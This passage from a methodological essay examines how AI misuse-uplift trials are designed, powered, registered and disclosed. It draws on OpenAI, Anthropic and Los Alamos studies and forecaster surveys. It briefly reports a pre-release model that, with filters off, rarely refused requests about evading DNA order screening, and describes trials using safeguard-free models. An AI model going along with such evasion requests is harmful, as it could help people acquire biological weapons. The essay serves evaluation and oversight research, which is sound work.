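The second row is roughly the Active Site trial's primary result. It would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5, so researchers need to fix the margin before they see the data. Researchers have not agreed on a margin. *Principles and Guidelines* asks them to set a threshold for practical significance in advance, but gives no figure for misuse. The starting rate also matters, because a 5-point increase would less than double a rate of 6.6% but would multiply a rate of 1% by six.

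Once the burden of proof is reversed, a small trial no longer helps a company, because its wide confidence interval is likely to cross the margin. A carelessly run trial can still help the company, because carelessness hides real differences, as contamination does. The European Medicines Agency recommends against running a non-inferiority trial without a placebo arm if researchers have reason to doubt that the trial could detect a difference. An uplift study of this kind would therefore need the extra arm described earlier, whose members get help known to work.

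### How many participants?

The standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of people needed in each arm:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two z values come from the normal distribution. For 90% power, z_β is 1.282. For a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, z_α is 1.645, and for a two-sided test at 0.005 it is 2.807. The Active Site team expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the one-sided 0.05 level, the formula gives 8.56 × 0.393 ÷ 0.0467, or about 72 people per arm. (A variant that pools the two rates gives 75, the figure the team used.)

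To rule out a rise of 5 points, researchers replace the difference on the bottom of the formula with the margin. If AI truly has no effect, both success rates are the same:

| Goal, with 90% power | Per arm, one-sided 0.05 | Per arm, two-sided 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% | 72 | 141 |
| Detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% | 350 | 680 |
| Rule out a rise of 5 points from 6.6% | 420 | 820 |

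With the 2.5% error rate that the European draft uses, the 420 people per arm become about 520. All the figures in the bottom row assume that the model adds nothing. If it really adds 2 points, the true effect is only 3 points below the 5-point margin, and the 420 becomes about 1,330. A margin of 1 point would take more than 10,000 people per arm even if the model added nothing.

A trial with 420 people in each arm would cost more than $10 million at the Active Site trial's cost per participant. That is an overestimate because some of the costs are fixed, but few organisations could recruit 840 novices and supervise them in a laboratory for eight weeks.

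Hong and colleagues got their expected rates by simulating the three core tasks. They assumed that 58.5% of the internet-only arm would succeed at assembling DNA, but about 18% did. After the trial, they estimated that it had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 on the primary outcome and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. From a baseline of 6.6%, those ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% with AI. Even these power estimates look too high, because a direct calculation for Fisher's exact test, which the team used in the end, gives only about 24% power for an odds ratio of 2.

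A low success rate in the control group makes it harder to detect a doubling but easier to rule out a rise of a fixed number of percentage points. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% takes a large trial because the rise is only 6.6 points. Ruling out a 5-point rise would take about 420 people per arm at that rate, compared with about 1,700 if half the control group succeeded. Researchers who plan a trial around the wrong base rate can therefore end up with too few people for one question and enough for another. A larger pilot would help, as would checking the overall success rate partway through, without separating the arms, and recruiting more people if it is lower than expected.

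### What forecasters expected

Experts also misjudged how many people would succeed. Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The medians were:

| | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
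| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. There were only 17 virologists, and their predictions did not differ significantly from everyone else's, so these results don't show that virologists are poor forecasters. But a power calculation based on the specialists' predictions would have been badly wrong.

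A trial's statistical power depends on the size of the effect. This trial was too small to detect a doubling of the success rate, but it provided strong evidence against the forecast that 27% of novices in the AI arm would finish. If that forecast were right, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change seems right for a trial of novices using models that would soon be out of date.

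The second survey also asked about hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast for an outbreak rose to 0.7% in a scenario where 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Regulators could use answers like these to choose a margin, by asking how much uplift would raise the risk by more than they consider acceptable. The answers would still be opinions, and the same people had just overestimated the effect of AI. They expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed if the trial were actually repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

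### OpenAI's 2024 study and the problem of many comparisons

An early dispute over a biology study shows how much the choice of statistical test can matter. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists assigned to GPT-4 got a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 points in the other group.

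OpenAI's researchers compared the arms on five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and self-rated difficulty) for each task and each group, which makes 50 comparisons. Two or three of these would probably look significant by luck even if GPT-4 had no effect, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons and so lowered it from 0.05 to 0.001. None of the differences was significant after the correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The researchers reported in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only that.

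Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the study should have tested only whether a language model makes people more accurate, since that was its purpose. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis. He also pointed out that a non-significant result can't prove that there is no effect, especially with 25 people in each group.

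Marcus was right about the main question, but the study had five measures, and OpenAI's account doesn't identify one as primary. Choosing total accuracy after seeing that its result is significant is itself a minor form of cherry-picking. If the researchers had preregistered total accuracy as the primary outcome, they could have tested it at the full 0.05 level, and there would have been little to dispute.

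Some of his other evidence is weaker. He noted that the biologists did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and that five coin tosses all come up heads only once in 32 tries. But the same people did all five tasks, so if chance had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, all five results would tend to favor GPT-4. He also observed that on one task, four of 25 biologists reached a high score with GPT-4 and only one of 25 without it. With so few high scorers, the one-sided P value for this fourfold difference is about 0.17.

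The correction made effects much harder to detect. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test at 0.05 has about a 55% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, usually considered medium-sized. At 0.001, the chance falls to about 9%. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects, and that missing a danger may be much worse than a false alarm. The phrase "at most" was therefore too strong, because it describes an upper limit on the effect, which a non-significant test can't provide.

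Reversing the burden of proof also changes how researchers should handle multiple outcomes. If a company wants to claim that its model gives no meaningful uplift on any of five tasks, the model has to pass a non-inferiority test on all five. Each extra task adds another chance to fail, so the tests need no Bonferroni correction. But the trial has to be larger, because with 90% power on each task, a harmless model would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent.

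### A threshold of 0.005

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance threshold, P < 0.005, for new claims about the effects of AI, following a 2018 proposal to redefine statistical significance across science. Its reasons are that early studies can set precedents, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and companies and governments may act on the results.

The stricter threshold makes a big difference when most of the claims tested are false. Suppose researchers test 100 claims, ten of which are true, in trials with 90% power. At the usual two-sided 0.05 level, they would find nine true effects and four or five false ones, so about a third of their discoveries would be wrong. At 0.005, with trials large enough to keep the same power, only about one discovery in 20 would be wrong.

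Few uplift studies are large enough for this. Under the framework, researchers without earlier evidence should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which takes roughly 210 to 370 people per arm at the 0.005 level. The median study in the interviews described earlier had 110 participants in total. A trial the size of Active Site's would have had about an 8% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, and only a 58% chance of detecting the rise of nearly 22 points that the team had planned for.

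The 0.005 threshold is therefore a poor rule for raising the alarm about a dangerous model. A company can respond to weak evidence of danger by adding temporary safeguards and running a larger trial, and it shouldn't wait for near certainty before doing so. The threshold makes more sense for a company that advertises its model's benefits. It would also suit a claim of safety if the researchers used a non-inferiority test, because false reassurance would then be rare, but this would require 820 people per arm, as the bottom row of the table shows. The framework suggests that researchers "consider equivalence testing" when they expect little or no effect, but in a misuse study such a test should be compulsory for anyone who claims safety.

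Its other advice on P values is easier to adopt. It recommends reporting the exact value with an effect size and a confidence interval, and describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or non-significant. It also allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. With the graded labels, the Active Site result for cell culture would be suggestive in both analyses, and it would matter less that one P value was 0.059 and the other 0.025.

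### Description instead of hypothesis tests

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects significance testing for uplift studies. The researchers, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Each participant had two attempts to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a routine three-day procedure.

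On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. The researchers had defined success as passing a laboratory test that confirmed the protein, and only three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other passed. None of these gaps is informative. The one-sided P value for the first-attempt difference, three against one, is 0.26, and with groups this small even a difference of five against two would not be significant at the 0.05 level. An expert also helped people in both groups when they got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

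The Los Alamos team argues that formal tests don't make sense because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. It would prefer researchers to record the number and type of mistakes at each stage and watch how people use the AI. In an earlier version of the study, for example, volunteers used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on machines that had none. Such observations can show where an AI's help fails and where developers might add safeguards. The team also recommends splitting the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which would have made the Active Site trial more informative.

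But differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them and report wider intervals. They don't invalidate a randomized comparison. The team also says that nobody currently uses uplift studies for a simple yes-or-no decision. AI companies do make such decisions when they release a model, and they can't learn from a description of people's mistakes whether the model made success more likely. They would need the comparison too.

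The team's rule for choosing a sample size, which is to divide one by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a recent failure, has problems too. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the AI group should have about 100 people, so that researchers can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, researchers would have a 37% chance of seeing no such case, and they would need about 300 people to reduce that chance to 5%. Even if one person succeeds, researchers can't tell whether the AI was responsible without an equally large control group. Testing 100 people who each try once is also a poor way to represent one person who tries 100 times and learns from every failure.

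### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis estimates the probability that uplift exceeds a given size, which is closer to what decision-makers want to know. Researchers start with a prior, a distribution that describes which effects they consider plausible before the trial. They then update it with the trial data to get a posterior, which describes which effects are plausible afterwards.

On the Active Site trial's primary outcome, four of the 77 people in the AI arm succeeded, as did five of the 76 in the other arm. With a prior under which every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely in each arm, the posterior probability that AI access raised the success rate is about 36%. The probability that it raised the rate by more than 5 percentage points is about 6%.

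After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that gave a more worrying result, a 78% probability that AI increased success at the three core tasks together. Its central estimate was 1.32 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The observed ratio was only 0.79, but the model also uses the results for the individual tasks, most of which favoured the AI arm. The number of people who finished did not change, so the rise from 36% to 78% comes from the model's structure and this additional data.

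This flexibility is the main objection to Bayesian methods in a field where sponsors hope for a particular answer. A company could choose a prior that treats large uplift as almost impossible, and a small trial would do little to shift that belief. Basing the prior on expert forecasts is also risky, since the virologists' forecasts would have pulled the estimate towards a large effect that didn't appear. Researchers can reduce the problem by registering the model and prior in advance, then reporting the result under both a sceptical prior and one that treats large uplift as plausible. If the two results support different decisions by the company, the trial was too small to settle the question.

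The probability of danger a company should accept also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 19 times as much harm as adding safeguards to a harmless one, safeguards are the better choice whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5%. If the company counts a rise of more than 5 points as dangerous, the simple analysis above puts that probability at 6%, and the published interval from the larger statistical model implies roughly 15%. By this rule, the company should have added safeguards to the mid-2025 models, even though the trial's P value was 0.759.

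## Do medical rules on ethics, registration and disclosure fit?

A misuse trial with more participants gives better evidence, but it also gives more people practice at something dangerous. In a drug trial, the people at risk are mostly the patients who take the drug. Participants in a misuse trial face ordinary risks, such as a laboratory accident, distressing material, or a leak of chat logs that show them planning an attack. The larger danger may be to outsiders who have never heard of the study. A participant or a reader of the published paper might later use what they learned. Outsiders also suffer if a careless study leads a company to release a dangerous model as safe.

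Publication usually reaches far more people than the trial does. If one person in 100,000 would misuse a dangerous skill, a trial that teaches it to 150 people has about a 0.15% chance of including such a person. If 100,000 people read instructions taken from the trial, the chance that at least one would misuse the skill is 63%. The comparison is rough, because people learn more from practice than from a document, and a study of weapons may attract unusual volunteers.

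### Four rules made for patients

Medical researchers need an ethics board's approval before they start a trial. The board weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits, but it may pay little attention to risks to anyone else. Under the US rules for federally funded research on people, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board that follows these rules could approve an exercise in planning an attack because the participants are adults who only type at computers and face little risk. An AI company that pays for its own study may not legally need a board's approval.

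Uplift researchers should keep ethics review and add reviewers who can judge the danger to people outside the study. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended advisory boards suited to the subject, for example with national security advisers for a study of bioterrorism. The Active Site trial had approval from both an ethics board and a biosafety committee, which is a reasonable model for laboratory work.

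Informed consent transfers more easily. Participants should know beforehand what material they will see, who will keep their chat logs, what they must keep secret, and what the researchers will do if someone seems to have harmful intentions. Researchers may be tempted to hide the purpose of the study, since people who know they are playing a terrorist may hold back. Ethics boards sometimes allow this if the researchers explain the purpose afterwards, but hiding it is hard to justify when the work concerns mass killing. Participants can consent only to risks to themselves, and nobody can ask the public for its consent, so the board has to consider the public's interests.

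Medical researchers may randomize patients only if there is equipoise, or genuine uncertainty about which arm is better. This stops them from knowingly giving half the patients a worse treatment. In a misuse trial, people in the internet-only arm lose nothing they need, so there is little harm for the rule to prevent. Applied literally, it would even rule out an arm with expert coaching, which researchers would include because they expect it to work. Equipoise matters more in studies of benefits, such as a trial that gives some pupils an AI tutor for a year.

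Misuse studies need a different kind of uncertainty. They put outsiders at some risk, so researchers should run them only if the answer is unknown and could change a decision. Anthropic applies a similar test in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model). The company says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. That is sensible, but a company that makes this decision itself could also skip trials whose results might be inconvenient.

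Large drug trials often have an independent committee that watches the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. An uplift trial needs one too because, although nobody in the control arm is getting sicker, the public may already be using the model. Suppose that halfway through a trial, 12 of 30 people in the AI arm have succeeded, compared with two of 30 in the control arm. That gap is about three standard errors, roughly where the RECOVERY trial's committee would have considered stopping. The committee should tell the company immediately, and probably a government body as well, instead of waiting months for a paper.

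The protocol should state who gets this warning and what result triggers it, because a company that learns of a bad result privately has a reason not to disclose it. It should also let the committee halt the trial for reasons that rarely arise in medicine, such as a leak of the participants' plans or a participant asking the model about a real target.

### Reporting harms when success is the harm

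Under CONSORT, researchers report harms alongside the main outcome. In a misuse trial, the main outcome is a dangerous ability, so every extra success in the AI arm indicates greater danger to the public. Researchers should therefore report that danger separately from harm to participants.

Harm to participants includes injuries, distress and breaches of privacy. Researchers should report the number of these in each arm, even if it is zero, which the Active Site paper did not do. If three people in the AI arm burn themselves while following a chatbot's instructions and nobody in the control arm gets hurt, readers learn something about the quality of the advice as well as the safety of the laboratory.

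A report on danger to the public should start with the success rates in both arms. It should also cover whether participants could still do the task weeks later, and whether the model showed dangerous abilities outside the planned tasks. If the researchers find a weakness in the model's safeguards, they should tell the developer first and leave the details out of the paper. They can still publish that they found one, when they reported it, and whether the developer fixed it.

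Outside testers already publish accounts of safety failures without showing anyone how to exploit them. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests related to evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every such request.

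### Why medicine registers trials

In 1980, British researchers gave heart attack patients lorcainide, a drug similar to those tested in the CAST trial. Nine of about 50 patients on the drug died, compared with one of about 50 on a placebo. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the researchers did not publish the result until 1993. By then they recognised that their result might have been an early warning about this type of drug.

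Researchers had called for public registries for years, but a scandal helped make registration compulsory. In 2004, New York State sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed unfavourable trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children and teenagers. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing. Later that year, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered before enrolling patients, with a short period for existing trials to register.

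Uplift studies have the same problem, except that the result a company would want to hide is a large effect. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, and its developer runs four trials with 50 people in each arm. The four estimates will average about 10 points, but the lowest will typically be about 3. If the company publishes only that trial and no registry lists the other three, readers will be badly misled even if every number in the paper is accurate.

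### How to keep a secret and still be checked

Medicine increasingly expects researchers to publish their protocol, analysis plan and data. Uplift researchers can't always do so safely. A grading scheme may identify the mistakes that would make an attack fail, and the chat logs of successful participants may amount to instructions. Companies also want to protect commercial secrets, such as how they get the best performance from a model.

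These reasons justify withholding some material, but not basic facts about the design. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a trial had 12 people in one arm and six in the other, or that its confidence interval was wide. Yet one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that readers of model reports often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. The interviewees thought researchers should decide how much detail to give each audience, instead of choosing between complete openness and complete secrecy.

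Choosing a harmless task makes the problem smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* could describe its procedure openly because it used a routine technique and harmless bacteria. For more sensitive studies, there are several compromises:

| Option | What the public sees | What it prevents | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed registration | The sponsor, the date and a code that identifies the plan | Rewriting the plan after seeing the data | The company may never open it |
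| Delayed registration | The full plan after a fixed date | Permanent concealment | The model may be obsolete by then |
| Redacted protocol | Everything except the marked gaps | Blanket secrecy | Readers can't judge what is missing |
| Secure access | An outside reviewer's conclusions | Unchecked claims about secret data | The company may choose the reviewer and the terms |
| Independent confirmation | A statement on whether the researchers followed their plan | Undeclared changes | Researchers can faithfully follow a bad plan |

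Sealed registration relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, in this case the trial plan. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash alone. The researchers post the hash in a public registry before the trial. Afterwards, they give the file to a reviewer, who recalculates the hash and checks that it matches. They should add a long random string to the file before calculating the hash, because an outsider might otherwise guess the wording of a short plan and test each guess against the posted hash.

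Even with a hash, a company could seal 20 plans with different primary outcomes and open only the one that gave a convenient result. The registry should therefore show how many plans each company has sealed for each model, and which ones are still sealed after a deadline.

Delayed registration has a precedent in medicine. The US registry normally keeps entries for trials of new medical devices out of public view until the FDA approves or clears the device. This protects the manufacturer's secrets, but the entry for a device that never reaches the market may stay hidden. An uplift registry should instead publish each entry on a fixed date, perhaps a year after the trial starts, and withhold only hazardous passages for longer.

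Redaction works best if somebody trustworthy can read the missing parts. In 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that two papers on bird flu leave out key details, which officials would share with scientists who needed them. Nobody set up a workable system for sharing them, and in March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions in full. Uplift researchers should arrange access before they redact anything. For each gap in the public version, they should also state whether the reason is safety or commercial secrecy, and who made the decision.

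Reviewers with secure access can have conflicts of interest. In a note on its independence, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic did not pay for its evaluation of how well Claude Mythos 5.2 can do AI research. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This disclosure is useful, and the lack of payment removes one conflict. But METR still relies on Anthropic for access, and readers can't see what Anthropic changed. Reviewers could also state whether any of the company's edits altered a conclusion.

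Researchers can protect their right to publish by putting it in a contract before the trial. Paskov and colleagues caution that this depends on bargaining power, because a small research group that needs a company's model may have to accept the company's terms.

Independent confirmation is probably the option that requires the least work. An auditor with access to a sealed plan could check an uplift study within a day, much as Goldacre and colleagues checked medical papers. The auditor could then publish a one-page report on whether the outcomes, sample size, exclusions and analysis matched the plan, and whether the sponsor had registered other trials of the same model.

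### What developers publish

Few developers reported uplift trials in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and lists a trial only for Anthropic. The comparison evidently leaves out older work, because OpenAI had published its trial of GPT-4 in 2024. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

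More recent reports may still say little about human users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical capabilities in separate sections. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three of the card's biology evaluations. All three test the model alone, on predicting the results of unpublished experiments, developing computational methods, and carrying out simulated laboratory work.

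Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe several human studies:

| Model | Task | With the model | Without it | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Write a protocol for making a difficult virus | 12 people | 6 people | 16 hours |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Plan a biological catastrophe | 10 people | None described | Up to 16 hours |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Plan the use of a new chemical agent | 7 people | 3 people | Not stated |
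| Mythos 5 (June) | Plan a biological catastrophe | 5 teams of three | None described | Not stated |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Protect a crop from an engineered disease | 5 teams of two | None described | 16 hours |

None of these accounts gives a confidence interval in the text. The most informative study is Anthropic's virus trial for Claude Mythos Preview. The participants were biologists with PhDs and no weapons background. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 and checked 18 points at which an error would make the procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these critical errors, compared with 6.6 for another ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. In five runs without a human participant, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical errors notable.

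Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview did "significantly better" than the internet-only group, but the text gives no P value, and the control group's score appears only in a chart. One group had 12 people and the other had six, so a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. The model may well have helped, but small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

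The comparison between models is even less certain. In an earlier trial, ten people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the people who used its successor, Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.5 users had four days to complete their 16 hours, while the later groups had three, and the Opus 4.5 users may also have been more able. Anthropic's account doesn't mention random assignment, blinding, ethics review or preregistration, so readers can't tell whether the company did any of these things.

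In the other Mythos Preview trial, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. A control arm isn't needed to show that everyone failed. But ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, so the trial is weak evidence that the model's users can't produce such plans.

The June card for Mythos 5 gives even less detail. Anthropic states that the chemists with the model showed "significant uplift" over the three without it, but reports no scores for either group. If "significant" has its statistical meaning, the groups' scores must have barely overlapped. There are 21 possible pairs of one chemist with the model and one without, and a two-sided rank test is significant at the 0.05 level only if the chemist without the model scored better in at most one of them.

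Anthropic also ran a crop protection exercise in June. Two of three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams that included plant disease specialists, and the company suggested that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. In a second exercise in September, with a new model and five teams, the specialists scored slightly higher. Every team in both exercises used AI, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

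Some recent exercises use people's guesses in place of a control arm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November card, in which graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. These estimates may be right, but the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about biological risk but wants to know what number would have changed it.

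Anthropic has changed its more serious threshold for biological and chemical risk. In April, the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" expert-backed teams create new weapons with catastrophic potential. The company acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already provided such help, but explained that it had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert. By September, the threshold required a model to functionally substitute for scarce specialists.

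The new wording is clearer, and Anthropic publicly explained its reasons for the change, much as researchers following CONSORT do when they change a trial outcome. But the company revised the threshold after its models had arguably met the old one. If it had registered each version with a date and a reason, outsiders could more easily judge whether it made the change to clarify the threshold or because the change was convenient.

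Anthropic has structural conflicts of interest because it sells the model, decides which version to test, sets the threshold and writes the report. It used outside graders in several studies, which helps, but the accounts of those studies omit who paid the graders and whether the graders do other work for the company. In the September red-teaming exercises, the experts rated the feasibility of scenarios they had developed themselves.

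### The developers' reasons and the critics' reply

Safety and commercial secrecy are the usual reasons for leaving out details, but Anthropic also gives practical ones. In April, it omitted tests that were no longer useful because an earlier model had already scored too high on them. In September, it said it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place.

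That argument is fair when the company assumes the worst. In April, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and it applied the safeguards for that danger anyway, so more precise evidence of uplift would have changed little. The argument is weaker when a company concludes that a model falls below a threshold, because that conclusion can justify lighter safeguards. Anthropic reached that conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but kept its extra restrictions on advanced biology.

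Critics responded to that decision in a September 2026 post, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. They agree that the model probably falls below the more serious threshold, but object that the finding depends too much on the opinions of a few people. They think fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and the third rated it zero.

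The critics' larger complaint is that Anthropic let outside groups check other risks, such as those from autonomous AI, but disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings. At a minimum, they want an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They point out that SecureBio has already done this for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports.

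This proposal keeps the hazardous details private, which largely answers the argument from secrecy. It also need not delay a release much. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Checking the records of an uplift trial with 18 participants should not take longer than SecureBio's work did.

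## What should a standard for uplift studies contain?

An outside assessor needs a list of what to check in an uplift trial. The field has not agreed on one, but several groups have published partial lists since early 2025.

### The drafts so far

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, comes closest to a working checklist. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, how evaluators built and scored it, how hard they tried to get the model to perform well (elicitation), how the model performed, what they compared it with, and how they interpreted the results. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and no points otherwise. For example, a developer gets half a point for stating whether a test could provide strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous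 ability. To get the full point, the developer must also state what score would count as such evidence, justify that score, and disclose whether it was chosen before running the test.

STREAM's criteria cover benchmarks. For uplift studies, it has only an appendix of provisional advice, with no scoring and no minimum. Researchers should disclose how they chose the task, what they meant by "novice", how they kept the control group away from AI, and what AI training the participants had.

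Some of the benchmark criteria would still be useful in an uplift standard because CONSORT has no equivalent. Under these criteria, developers report what result would have changed their conclusion, whether there was notable disagreement about the interpretation, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. Interpretation time matters because a reassuring result deserves less trust if staff examined it for two days than if they examined it for two months.

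*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three 2025 model reports with STREAM. All three had gaps, but each gave details that the others left out. If one company can safely publish a detail, its competitors have a weaker case for keeping the same detail secret.

*Principles and Guidelines* is the most complete draft for uplift trials themselves. Its five principles correspond to five questions:

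- Does the outcome measure the ability that researchers care about (construct validity)?
- Did access to AI cause the difference (internal validity)?
- Which other people, tasks and models does the result apply to (external validity)?
- How strong is the statistical evidence (statistical conclusion validity)?
- Can outsiders check and repeat the work (transparency, repeatability and verification)?

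Each of the 33 guidelines comes with practical steps, a reason and the stage of research it applies to. For instance, researchers should log participants' activity so they don't mistake extra effort for extra ability. They should also disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models.

The framework has four levels of transparency. Researchers disclose what they did, share their materials, have an outsider confirm that the materials are complete, and finally have independent teams repeat the analysis or the study. The last level matters because a second analysis can reach the same conclusion but produce a different estimate. In research the framework cites on the social and behavioural sciences, 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. Agreement on the general conclusion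 isn't enough if a company's decision depends on whether uplift is 4 points or 6.

This draft first appeared at a workshop in 2026. It has not been through a pilot or systematic community review, and nobody has tested whether following it improves research. It also covers all AI trials, so parts of it are a poor fit for misuse studies. The data guideline calls for researchers to deposit participants' data and all study materials, including prompts, in public repositories, with no exception for hazardous content. Another guideline suggests offering the control group AI access afterwards. That is fair in a trial of AI tutoring, but researchers running a misuse trial should not give the control group a model with its safeguards off.

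*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (January 2026) covers only misuse. It lists nine public evaluations of whether models help people with harmful tasks. Four give no sample size, and only one has public data. The paper proposes that studies have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and recommends equivalence tests before anyone claims safety.

Its main measure is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. This ratio is easy to understand but can mislead. The paper's example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase, so a rise from 5% to 20% would not count. If 30% of people succeed without AI, a fivefold increase is impossible. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that calls for the highest scrutiny. But if each arm has 20 people and the only success is in the AI arm, the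 ratio is also infinite, even though chance alone would put a single success in that arm half the time. An uplift standard should therefore keep CONSORT's rule of reporting both absolute and relative effects.

Paskov and colleagues collected nine solutions from their interviews:

- shared libraries of tasks
- conventions for choosing controls and reference points
- training participants in AI use, or adjusting for their skill
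- fixed model versions
- ways to prevent contamination and spillover
- natural experiments, such as phased product releases
- AI tools that speed up research, including AI agents that try out a task before people do
- further analysis after the trial, using chat logs
- security advice and different levels of access to sensitive results

They present these as places where effort might have a large effect, and don't prescribe any of them. The shared tasks and control conventions, which no team can create alone, would probably help a standard most, because trials with the same task and control are much easier to compare.

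Governments have not filled the gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, left uplift studies out of the scope of its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, though it may cover them later. For now, the guidance refers readers to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which covers studies of general-purpose AI from design to documentation.

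### What other fields supply

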